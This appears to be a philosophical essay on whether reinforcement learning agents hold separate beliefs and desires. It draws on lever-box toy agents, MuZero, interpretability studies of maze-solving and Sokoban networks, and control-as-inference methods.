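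Back at the levers, the planner works out that left leads to the blue room, which now has a 0.5 chance of water, and that right leads to the red room, which has a 0.9 chance of food. It presses right. The successor-representation agent has updated its expectations for the rooms, but its stored expectation for the left lever is still 0.9 for food, so it presses left, as does the value learner. As either of these two agents keeps pressing left, its value for left drifts down toward 0.5, its current value for right. An agent that always chose the higher value could therefore miss the food in the red room for a long time. This is one reason designers often make learners choose at random occasionally.

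| | Food becomes worthless | The rooms swap contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Switches at once | Switches at once |
| Successor representation | Switches at once | Has to press the levers again |
| Value learner | Needs six unrewarded presses | Has to press the levers again |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a similar test for people. Participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. Later they see only the ends of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and then choose between the two starting points. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty with changed transitions, as the successor representation predicts.

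The successor representation looks Humean because it keeps expectations in M and wants in r, and an engineer can edit the two separately. But M still contains some of the agent's old preferences, because it predicts where the agent will go under its current policy, and that policy reflects what the agent wanted in the past. Suppose the blue room always had a bowl of water next to the food, and the agent never drank from it. When food becomes worthless, M still predicts food and no water after a left press, so left gets a value of 0. A planner would take into account that it could go left and drink.

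### Is a stored action value a besire?

The value learner's 0.9 for left seems to fit the definition of a besire. It is a prediction, since it is wrong if the lever stops giving food, and the learner then corrects it. It also drives the choice, because the learner presses left when 0.9 is the higher number. It can't be split into a fact about the lever and a desire for food, because a 90 percent chance of something worth 1 produces the same number as a 45 percent chance of something worth 2, or a certainty of something worth 0.9. An engineer who wanted to remove the learner's desire for food but keep its knowledge of the levers could only edit the 0.9, which combines the two.

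A Humean can reply that the 0.9 is an ordinary belief about how much reward a left press will bring, and that the desire is a general desire for reward, located in the rule that picks the action with the highest value. If an engineer reversed this rule, the learner would press the right lever with the same stored numbers, so the numbers do not motivate by themselves. But the planner's reward estimates would also stop working as desires if it picked the worst plan instead of the best. A state can motivate only in a system that acts on it, so reversing the rule does not show that the stored value is merely a belief.

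There is also little evidence that the value learner has a general desire for reward. On the thin account of desire, a learner with that desire would be disposed to do whatever it believed would bring reward. Suppose someone leaves an open bag of food beside the lever. The learner has no stored value for reaching into the bag and cannot work one out from the fact that the bag contains food, so it will keep pressing the lever until it happens to try the bag.

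The stored value does not have both directions of fit toward the same content. When the lever stops giving rewards, the learner lowers the number and does nothing to make the rewards resume. Bromwich's version of a besire allows for this, since on her view a moral belief is supposed to match one thing and motivates another. The value is supposed to match how much reward a left press brings, and it moves the learner to press left. It is closer to a belief that an action is worth doing than to the hen's food call, which both tells her chicks that there is food and calls them to it. I think it is fair to call the value a besire on this modest definition.

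Other learners store a policy without any action values. Suppose an agent has learned only to press left 80 percent of the time. This tendency drives its behaviour, but it is not a prediction, so it cannot be false and is a poor candidate for a besire. Some critics of the idea that brains represent action values prefer to model behaviour with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that these methods are not really free of value. Many of them estimate values during training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. But if the finished agent acts without using those estimates, they cannot be besires that drive its behaviour.

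### World models that reward has shaped

The planner in the lever box has a world model that represents food and water regardless of their value to the planner. Many real planners separate prediction from value less cleanly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans in games without knowing the rules in advance. MuZero converts what it observes into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. For each move it considers, its model predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. From each hidden state, it also predicts a policy and a value. A search procedure uses these predictions to explore sequences of moves and recommend the next move.

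Training moves MuZero's predicted rewards toward the rewards it received, its predicted values toward better value estimates, and its predicted policies toward the moves its search recommended. It never compares a predicted observation with the real one. The MuZero paper says that the hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

Researchers call this idea value equivalence. A Bellman update calculates the value of a situation from the reward there and the value of what comes next. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that a model is value equivalent to the real environment for a given set of policies and value functions if it produces the correct update for all of them, even if it is wrong about everything else. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest assumption, training a variant of MuZero makes its model approximately value equivalent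 for the policy that generated its data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model can be bad at reconstructing images but good for making decisions, or the other way round.

In the lever box, a system like MuZero would not need to distinguish food from water, since both are worth 1 and both end the trial. If food then became worthless, the system's model might have no part that represents food, and so no weight to set to 0. Although it plans, it would have to learn of the change from experience, as the value learner does.

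Some evidence suggests that MuZero does adapt slowly. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) tests how quickly an agent adjusts its behaviour after a local change in its task. On Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, MuZero did much better than Sarsa(λ), which learns values without a model. But it still fell well short of an ideal planner. The paper tentatively suggests that learning from the agent's own current behaviour makes a model less adaptable. The result doesn't show whether MuZero failed to represent the relevant facts or represented them but used them badly.

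*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also trained MuZero to predict observations. This made the model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change its behavior. An agent that plays for a fixed reward may have little use for the extra detail, though the detail might matter more if the reward changed.

Other systems with learned models differ in how much of the scene they predict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 extension of MuZero that handles chance events by adding a step between the agent's action and the next state. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn to predict images as well as rewards. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) adapted the LoCA test for these two systems, using a simulated arm that earns reward while its tip is on a target. Because DreamerV2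 has a separate reward model, the researchers could plot its estimated reward at each stage of training. In such a system, it makes sense to ask whether the reward estimate has changed while the picture of the arm has stayed the same.

MuZero's narrow model does not by itself refute the Humean, because an agent's desires can determine which facts it represents without making its representation of those facts a desire. An angler's map might show only ponds and footpaths because the angler cares about nothing else, but it is still a map, and it is wrong if a pond has dried up. MuZero is a harder case because it predicts reward and value, so an engineer may be unable to change what it wants without also rebuilding its model.

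### Descriptions and goals that arise together

Aronowitz argues that people's values also shape how they divide up possibilities. She imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "should I have meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat something different. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values part of her old life. But Masha may have kept a habit of thought without the value behind it. Either way, her choice depends on something besides her beliefs about the food and how much she likes it.

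In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that an agent's descriptions and its goals arise together. They take inspiration from Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Someone who wants to walk to the park can treat six routes as equivalent. If she also wants coffee, she has to separate the routes that pass a café from those that don't.

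In their formal version, an experience h is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal g ranks probability distributions over experiences from better to worse. A "telic state" is a group of distributions that are equally good for the goal. The full set of telic states is:

S_g = Δ(H) / ~g

Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over experiences, and dividing it by ~g groups together the distributions that g ranks equally. The agent learns by changing its policy so that the experiences it produces become statistically closer to a group it prefers. A hungry rat and a thirsty rat in the same maze have different goals, so they would group their possible journeys differently.

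This makes the agent's categories depend on its goal. But the probability of an experience also depends on the environment, and Amir and colleagues assume the agent already has a fixed model of which observations will follow its actions. If the rat becomes thirsty, its ranking and telic states change, while its model of the maze can stay the same. A Humean can call the model a belief and the ranking a desire, and treat the telic states as a product of the two. To avoid this division, the theory would also need to explain how the agent learns its model of the environment from its goal. Amir and colleagues suggest that telic agents might adapt more easily when a reward moves. One could test this by comparing them with the three agents in the lever box.

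### What an agent's desires answer to

In a planner, the reward estimate is the obvious candidate for a desire. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, instead holds that the agent's aims are captured by the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the agent receives. Designers or biology set this rule in advance, and on his view the values the agent learns are predictions. If the rule gives more reward for cheese than for grapes, an agent that knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes cannot choose grapes.

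Sripada considers the reply that an agent might eventually arrive at the right aims, just as people with different priors can come to agree given enough evidence. He answers that the analogy fails because reward changes an agent's values as evidence changes a person's credences, but the reward function is the standard that guides the learning. His answer resembles Sinhababu's principle that reasoning never creates a desire from scratch.

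In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes identifies the agent's desires with two things it has learned, its value function and its model of reward. He compares the learning procedure to a demon that edits these desires to match the reward the agent receives. Someone who has learned to want sweets does not automatically want the brain signals that sweets cause, even after she finds out about those signals. Similarly, Byrnes argues that such an agent is generally trying to do something, but usually not to maximise its reward signal. His account better explains what a trained agent does, because the agent chooses using its own estimates and may have no access to the reward function.

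A learned reward estimate still behaves partly like a belief, because the planner revises it when the reward it receives doesn't match. Suppose the planner gives food a weight of 1. When it finds its bowl empty, it keeps the weight and goes to get food, as we would expect of a desire. But if it eats the food and gets no reward, it lowers the weight, as if correcting a mistake.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Peter Carruthers argues that desires can be correct or incorrect because to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in, and this pleasure represents how good the thing is for the organism. When a woman considers eating a cake, for example, she imagines it, and her brain responds with some degree of pleasure. This response is incorrect if the cake would be bad for her. Carruthers thinks that such desires help people calculate which option is best. In his view, only the resulting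 intentions, and the automatic urge to act that comes with a desire, have world-to-mind fit, meaning that they are there to change the world.

The value learner's 0.9 fits this account well, since it measures how good an action is and can be incorrect. But it is correct only relative to a reward function, which the designers of an artificial agent choose. If they had given grapes the higher reward, preferring cheese would have been the mistake. A Humean could say that the reward function plays the role of the basic desire, even though the agent may not contain it. A similar issue arises for people in *We Don't Know Our Own Values*, whose central claim is that our brains treat "our values" as something to learn about in the way we learn facts. A commenter objects that this suggests our desires converge on something real, which he doubts. The reply is that a brain can work this way even if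 there is nothing for it to find.

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, argues that minds constantly assign reward and value to sensations, actions and much else, and that this guides what they select. For example, when each eye is shown a different picture, people see the two alternately, and tend to see the one associated with reward first or for longer. Haas defends the claim that minds evaluate as well as represent facts. She does not accept the stronger claim that evaluation comes before perception and thought, because she thinks the evidence is insufficient. Her view is therefore compatible with separate beliefs and desires, though it suggests that in people they are seldom isolated from each other.

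### Acting for reasons

Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents, using the same test he applies to language agents, which is sensitivity to instrumental value. Spam filters and other systems that learn from labelled examples do not get goals this way. All three agents in the lever box would pass the test. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin distinguishes this minimal agency from a more demanding kind, and argues that systems which use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of what we may reasonably call action for reasons.

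The planner might qualify, since it presses left because left leads to food, and it would stop if food lost its value or the lever no longer produced it. The value learner has only a higher number for one lever. MuZero also searches forward, so it seems to meet Butlin's condition, but its hidden states may represent little more than the rewards to come. If so, it might choose a move because the move scores well, without representing what about the board makes the move good.

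## A maze runner and a Sokoban player examined from the inside

MuZero has separate outputs for reward, value and policy, but many networks have no built-in world model or list of goals, so any division between facts and goals has to arise in training. Researchers have looked for such a division inside a network that navigates mazes and inside others that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### The cheese in the maze

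In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. At each step the network receives an image of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

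When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. The researchers analysed about 5,000 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close, and straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, whereas only the number of steps would matter to an agent that just wanted to reach the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

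They then looked inside the network for signs of the cheese's location. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By inspecting the grids, they found 11 channels in which the high values moved with the cheese. To test these channels, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the channels' values into the network as it ran on the first maze. The copied values changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the choice mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

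In one experiment, the researchers changed one number out of 32,768. They chose a square in the maze and set the value at the corresponding point in channel 55 to 5.5. The network often went toward that square, though nothing was there, and ignored the real cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and tried every square as a target. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the route. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are a kind of average per step, not success rates. If each move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the network would go straight to the target only about 1.3 percent of the time. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to steer toward. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than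 either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

The researchers also made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. They recorded its activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the network ran. In many mazes, the network moved just as it did when they hid the cheese from view, though in a few it did not.

### Belief, desire or besire?

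In a post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers wrote that they had modified the network's "runtime goals" and found what they thought was a "motivational API", a set of controls for its motives. But the edit to channel 55 might have given the network a false belief instead. If the network represents cheese on the empty square and separately tends to go to cheese, it will go there. It will also go there if the signal is a desire to reach that square, or a besire that both marks the cheese and draws the network to it. Subtracting the signal is just as ambiguous, because an agent will walk past the cheese if it either can't see it or doesn't want it.

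Some of the results favour the belief reading. In the unedited network, the signal moves when the cheese moves, as a record of the cheese's location should. When copied values marked a square far from the corner, the network tended not to go there, just as it often doesn't go to real cheese there. This suggests that some other part of the network determines whether a marked square is worth going to. However, the same behaviour could also come from a desire for the cheese that is weaker than a desire for the corner.

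Adding the cheese signal a second time did not make the network more likely to seek cheese, although we might have expected it to if the signal were a desire and the edit had strengthened it. But a signal for the top right corner had an equally lopsided effect. Adding it drew the network to the corner, while subtracting it did not keep the network away. So such asymmetries are weak evidence about what either signal is.

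We also can't learn much from the edited signal persisting when there was no cheese on the square. The network computes its channels afresh from each image, and the researchers reimposed their edit every time, so the signal could not give way.

To separate the three readings, researchers would need a situation in which the same fact calls for different behaviour. They could train a new network on mazes with a coloured border and several routes to an exit. When the border is green, reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10. When it is red, reaching the cheese gives −10 and reaching the exit gives 10. The researchers could then change the border's colour without moving the cheese and see what happens to the signal. They could also keep the border red and move the signal to an empty square on the shortest route to the exit.

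| If the signal is | When the border turns red | When researchers move the signal under a red border |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A belief about where the cheese is | It still marks the cheese | The network avoids the empty square |
| A desire to reach a place | It leaves the cheese and may mark the exit | The network heads for the empty square |
| A besire | It still marks the cheese | The signal draws the network to the empty square |

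A network with a besire of this kind would need some other part to hold it back from real cheese under a red border.

In this experiment, training with two borders might create a separation that the original network lacks. Cheese always earned 10 in the original training, so the network never needed to store the cheese's location separately from its attraction to the cheese. Researchers could instead keep the first half of the original network fixed and retrain only the second half to avoid cheese. If that worked, the signal could exist without the attraction. But, as with Smith's depressed man, the signal might have been a besire before the retraining and a plain belief afterward.

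### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. The network received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and another 10 for filling all four. It received a penalty of 0.01 for each step and 1 for pushing a box off a target. After training, it solved 97.3 percent of new levels.

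The network has three layers, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. To find out what these numbers represent, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal values. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off the square, if ever. The correct answers depend on the network's later moves, so the researchers recorded 3,000 games and trained the probes on what happened later in each.

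They tested the probes on another 1,000 games, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. For box pushes, a probe given only one square's numbers from the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. A similar probe given only the contents of that board square scored at most 0.31.

When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form routes from boxes to targets. The routes change as the network computes. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box, and then switched to a longer route around. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately, and the network solved more of the difficult levels.

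### Changing the plan

Accurate arrows might only be a by-product of whatever chooses the moves. To check, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's numbers so that squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route was marked with an arrow pointing along it. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. They tried to change the player's path in 200 levels and a box's path in 200, and compared the edits based on the probes with random edits of similar size.

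| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player's path, edit from the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's path, random edit | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, edit from the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random edit | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

These figures partly reflect how persistently the researchers intervened. They repeated the "never" edit at every step, and the success rate fell without it, especially for the player's path. Some of the effect may come from closing off the short route rather than from giving the network a new plan. But their examples show arrows appearing along the rest of the long route, where they had edited nothing. They also used edits to help the network, which had solved none of 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor. With suitable arrows added, it could solve some of them.

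Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found plans in a separately trained network of the same design and could read them without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry routes directly. A high value at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box there will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6 percent drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the route channels, and the drop was still 41.3 percent. By editing the channels for box movements, they could make the network take a different move they had chosen 86.3 percent of the time. They report that their main findings also hold in four other networks. The two studies share an author, so the second is not a fully independent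 replication, but it used different networks and a more direct method.

### A forecast that makes itself true

An arrow in the Sokoban network predicts a move and also helps to produce it. These two roles don't establish that it has both directions of fit toward the same content, a combination the value learner's besire lacked, because a plan can be an accurate forecast without being a belief. The shopper's list would still be a shopping list if Anscombe's detective stole it and used it to predict what would end up in the basket.

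Smith objects that a state with both directions of fit would have to disappear and endure at once. The arrows could still have both, because they concern the future. Until a box moves, nothing shows that its arrow is wrong, so the arrow can stay and guide the player. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network planned a different one. That resembles revising a belief in response to evidence, but agents also drop intentions that become impossible to carry out, as the hospital robot did with its intention to take the lift.

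Accuracy also can't explain which route the network chooses. If it planned the long route and followed it, its forecast would be just as accurate as a forecast of the short one. If it predicted that it would never move and then stood still, it would be right about every square. The network pushes boxes onto targets because training favoured some accurate forecasts over others, by rewarding it for filling targets. Unlike the value learner's training, this training never compared the forecasts with what happened later.

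The researchers also gave the network boards with boxes and targets but no player. Nothing could move on these boards, so an accurate forecast would have been "never" everywhere, but the network still planned routes. This fits the view that the arrows are plans, though the network had never been given such boards before and may have forecast badly. In some of these levels the routes disappeared after many steps. Bush and colleagues have no explanation for this, and the network could equally have been abandoning a forecast or a plan.

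A better test would repeatedly divert the player from its route without blocking the route or tampering with its plan. If the arrows worked as a forecast, they should come to include the detours, but if they worked as an intention, they should keep pointing along the route and the player should return to it. For now, the evidence favours calling the arrows intentions, which have a world-to-mind direction of fit and the sensitivity to facts that any workable plan needs.

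A Humean will then look for the belief and the desire behind the intention. Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly mark the targets, though some mark boxes or the player. These channels resemble the detective's record. The researchers did not identify a channel for wanting boxes on targets. The closest thing is in the network's weights, some of which build routes forward from the boxes while others build them backward from the targets.

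Other weights extend a route by one square, and these seem to combine a fact with a preference. Their pattern reflects where a push in a given direction takes a box, and their size affects which routes the network favours. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. The fact and the preference can probably vary separately. Taufeeque and colleagues made these weights 1.4 times larger, and the network, trained on 10-by-10 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 level. The change let it maintain longer routes without altering which way each weight pointed. It is harder to say whether anyone could change the larger goal as cleanly, because filling the targets was the goal of every level the network trained on.

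## Planning as inference from assumed success

The arrows in the Sokoban network were probably plans, although they also worked as forecasts. Control as inference builds plans out of forecasts. The program assumes that everything goes well and calculates which actions probably led to that outcome, instead of searching for the action that brings the most reward. If this is enough to produce purposeful behaviour, a Humean has to explain where the desire is in the program.

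Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1960 described how an algorithm for estimating a system's states from noisy measurements could also solve some control problems. Attias's *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (2003) treated a planner's actions as hidden variables, like the unseen causes of a measurement. His method calculates how probable each action is, assuming that the planner reaches its goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* compares this with perception. The methods a program uses to infer the state of the world from its observations can also infer what to do.

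Emanuel Todorov described a class of control problems in which choosing an action amounts to choosing the next situation. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper showed that these problems can be solved by inference. This let them use approximate inference on versions of a block-stacking task and a cooperative game that were too complex to solve exactly. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the framework now underlies several learning algorithms, including soft actor-critic, and some methods that language models use when they produce an answer.

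### The optimality variable

Attias's planner either reaches its goal or doesn't, but rewards come in degrees. Levine therefore adds a yes-or-no variable, O, to each moment. O = 1 means that the moment went optimally, and its probability depends on the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. A reward of 0 makes success certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −4 a probability of 0.02. The formula does not work for rewards above 0, because the probability would exceed 1. An engineer can avoid this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward.

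The exponential is convenient because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If a robot gets −1 at one step and −2 at the next, the probability that both steps go optimally is exp(−1) × exp(−2), which is exp(−3). So if we suppose that every step went optimally, the probability of a whole course of events is proportional to:

(its probability without that supposition) × exp(its total reward)

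If the robot can predict exactly what each action leads to and starts with no preference between actions, the course of events with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. Engineers can define success in other ways. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* that one common planning method counts a plan as optimal if its reward passes a threshold.

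### The soft value equation

To get a policy, the program works backward from the last step. For each situation and action, it calculates β(s, a), the probability that everything from then on goes optimally. It also calculates β(s), the average of these probabilities over the available actions, treating every action as equally probable before success is assumed. By Bayes' rule, an action's probability given success is proportional to β(s, a) / β(s).

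Levine then takes logarithms, which undo exponentials. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of β(s, a) and V(s) the logarithm of β(s). If we leave out a constant that depends only on the number of actions, the policy and the value of a situation are:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The sum is over all the actions available in s. If each action has only one possible result, s′, the value of the action is:

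Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

This closely resembles Q-learning, the method the value learner used to choose between levers, but Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while V(s) is a "soft" maximum to which every action contributes. If two actions have values of −1 and −2, the ordinary maximum is −1 and the soft maximum is about −0.69. If the values are −10 and −20, the soft maximum is almost exactly −10.

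Levine shows that this policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. This is why the soft maximum is higher than −1. The policy takes the better action 73 percent of the time when the values are −1 and −2, and more than 99.9 percent of the time when they are −10 and −20. An engineer can therefore make the robot more decisive by multiplying all its rewards by the same number greater than 1.

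### A want written as a probability

In the lever box, the planner had one set of numbers for what would happen and another for how good it would be. Here, reward becomes a likelihood, which is the probability of some evidence (everything went well) given a hypothesis (the robot took a certain action). An engineer who wants the robot to avoid delays expresses that desire in the grammatical form of a belief, by writing that success is improbable when there is a delay rather than that delays are bad.

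This is close to Price's version of desire-as-belief, since β(s, a) is also a conditional probability, though of success rather than of something good. Each engineer can define success differently, so a Humean can again reply that the desire is in the definition.

The form also makes some wants and expectations interchangeable. Levine notes that if some actions are more probable than others at the start, one can build the difference into the reward instead. For example, doubling an action's prior probability has the same effect on the policy as adding log 2, about 0.69, to its reward. A robot that usually takes the hall might have a strong prior for going that way or a higher reward for doing so, and we could not tell which from its choices. Similarly, a prior about assistants or a reward for refusing could make a chat model refuse equally often.

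### Wishful thinking

Exact inference goes wrong when the robot doesn't know what its actions will lead to. Suppose it has two routes to its charger, and its reward is −1 for each minute of delay. The hall always delays it by one minute. The kitchen causes no delay if the far door is open, but a four-minute delay if the door is shut. The door is open half the time, and the robot can't see it in advance. The kitchen's average reward is −2, so the hall is better, with a reward of −1.

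Suppose the robot makes 1,000 runs, choosing its route by tossing a coin, and a judge marks each run as a success with probability exp(reward). About 184 of the 500 runs through the hall succeed. In the kitchen, all 250 runs with the door open succeed, and so do about 5 of the 250 with the door shut. Of these 439 successful runs, 255, or 58 percent, went through the kitchen. A robot that uses these proportions as its policy will choose the kitchen, the worse route, more often than the hall.

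The door was open in 250 of the 255 successful runs through the kitchen, so assuming success raises the probability of an open door from 0.5 to 0.98. Multiplying the rewards by ten, which should make the robot choose better, makes it go through the kitchen more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Neither the 58 percent nor the 98 percent is a mistake in probability. If a run went through the kitchen and succeeded, the door probably was open. The mistake is to act as if success were assured, because the robot can choose its route but has no control over the door. Levine explains that exact inference in effect assumes that the agent has some control over how the world responds to its actions. The equation for an action's value becomes:

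Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

E is the average over the situations that might come next. The exponential means one very good possibility can outweigh several bad ones. The kitchen's value is about −0.68, higher than the hall's −1.

However, the robot could choose the kitchen without wishful thinking. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, notes that exact inference has the same objective as a known way of making an agent sensitive to risk. The robot could therefore have a distorted belief and an ordinary desire, or it could accurately believe that the door is open half the time and choose the kitchen because it likes risk. We could distinguish these cases by using the robot's estimate of the door for something else, such as telling a person with a trolley whether she can get through. The robot that likes risk would give her a 50 percent chance, while a robot that kept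 using the conditioned estimate would give her 98 percent.

The bad choice also depends on using the exponential to define success. Suppose the engineer instead sets the probability of success at 1 with no delay, 0.75 with a one-minute delay and 0 with a four-minute delay. The probability of success is then 0.75 through the hall and 0.5 through the kitchen, so the robot favours the hall. But given success in the kitchen, the probability that the door was open is now 1. A different definition of success can therefore correct the choice of route in this example, but the estimate conditioned on success still doesn't reliably predict whether the door will be open.

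### Holding the world fixed

The usual repair is to keep the world's probabilities as they are and let only the policy change. Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as an overly optimistic policy and correct it this way. The program looks for the policy whose results come as close as possible to the successful runs, while the door stays open exactly half the time. Levine shows that the value equation then uses the ordinary average of what comes next:

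Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

| | Exact inference | World held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the door is open, if the robot takes the kitchen | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Value of the hall | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the kitchen | −0.68 | −2 |
| Probability of choosing the hall | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Probability of choosing the kitchen | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The robot still takes the kitchen 27 percent of the time because the objective rewards some randomness, but it now favours the better route.

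Levine offers this as a solution to a practical problem and draws no conclusion about beliefs and desires, but it suggests that control as inference still needs something like the distinction between them. Although the method seemed to need only probabilities, to work well in an uncertain world it has to fit some of them to the evidence and others to the goal. If the robot finds the door open most mornings, it should raise its estimate from 0.5, but it should not raise it because an open door would be convenient. The policy, by contrast, should change when the goal changes.

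One test is whether the factual and motivating parts can vary separately. Suppose the engineer decides that a shut door matters less and changes its reward from −4 to −2. Under exact inference, the probability of an open door given success falls from 0.98 to 0.88, although nobody has learned anything about the door. When the world is held fixed, the probability of an open door stays at 0.5.

The supposition of success also persists the way a desire does. If the robot finds the door shut, it revises its estimate of the door but still supposes that everything will go well from there, and it uses that supposition to work out its next move. Levine shows that once the present situation is known, the calculation can ignore whether earlier steps went optimally.

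Levine shows that the repair is still inference, specifically variational inference, a standard technique for approximating one set of probabilities with a simpler one. But the rules of probability do not determine which parts the approximation may change. The engineer holds the door fixed because she knows the robot can choose its route but cannot control the door.

The argument also doesn't apply in a world where every action has one known result, because supposing success there cannot change what follows from an action, and exact inference needs no correction. Even in an uncertain world, the trained robot may not have separate beliefs and desires. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the program doesn't need a model of the world's probabilities, since it can sample outcomes by acting. During training, the real door would then be open half the time whatever the reward, and the robot could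 end up with a policy but no estimate of how often the door is open. So producing a good policy requires the distinction between beliefs and desires, but this doesn't show that an agent with a good policy must have them separately.

Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, also sees a philosophical commitment here. He associates control as inference with the traditional AI view that perception should build an accurate model of the world for control to use. He contrasts this with active inference, which puts the goals into the agent's predictions.

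### Is the optimality variable only a device?

One could reply that the optimality variable is a piece of mathematics, unrelated to mental states. No robot observes that a moment was optimal, and engineers introduce the variable only to use inference methods. Millidge calls such variables "dummy variables" and describes the exponential as "a mathematical trick". Levine shows that one can remove the variable and multiply the probability of each course of events by exp(reward), as Brian Ziebart did in 2010. He calls the choice between the two versions a "notational convenience".

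This reply is right that the equations do not show that a robot believes it will succeed. Supposing something is different from believing it, as in Archer's example of the man pretending to be Harry Potter. But if the variable is only a device, it is also not evidence that desires are really beliefs. Replacing desires with probabilities would require evidence that a system represents its own success as a fact about the world.

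The reply also leaves the problem with the kitchen unsolved. Without the variable, exact inference still weights the kitchen's good outcome by 1 and its bad outcome by 0.02, and so gives the kitchen a probability of 0.58. The argument for keeping facts and goals separate depends on this result, whatever the engineer calls the quantities.

### Inferring whole policies

Tolpin avoids optimality variables by inferring whole policies instead of courses of events. His method calculates the average total reward each policy would earn, given how the world works, and gives the policy a weight of exp(average reward). In the robot example, always taking the hall gets a weight of exp(−1) and always taking the kitchen gets exp(−2), so the hall has a probability of 0.73. This matches the repaired method, but Tolpin's method needs no repair because it averages over the door before taking the exponential.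 The program samples the world's responses without conditioning them on success.

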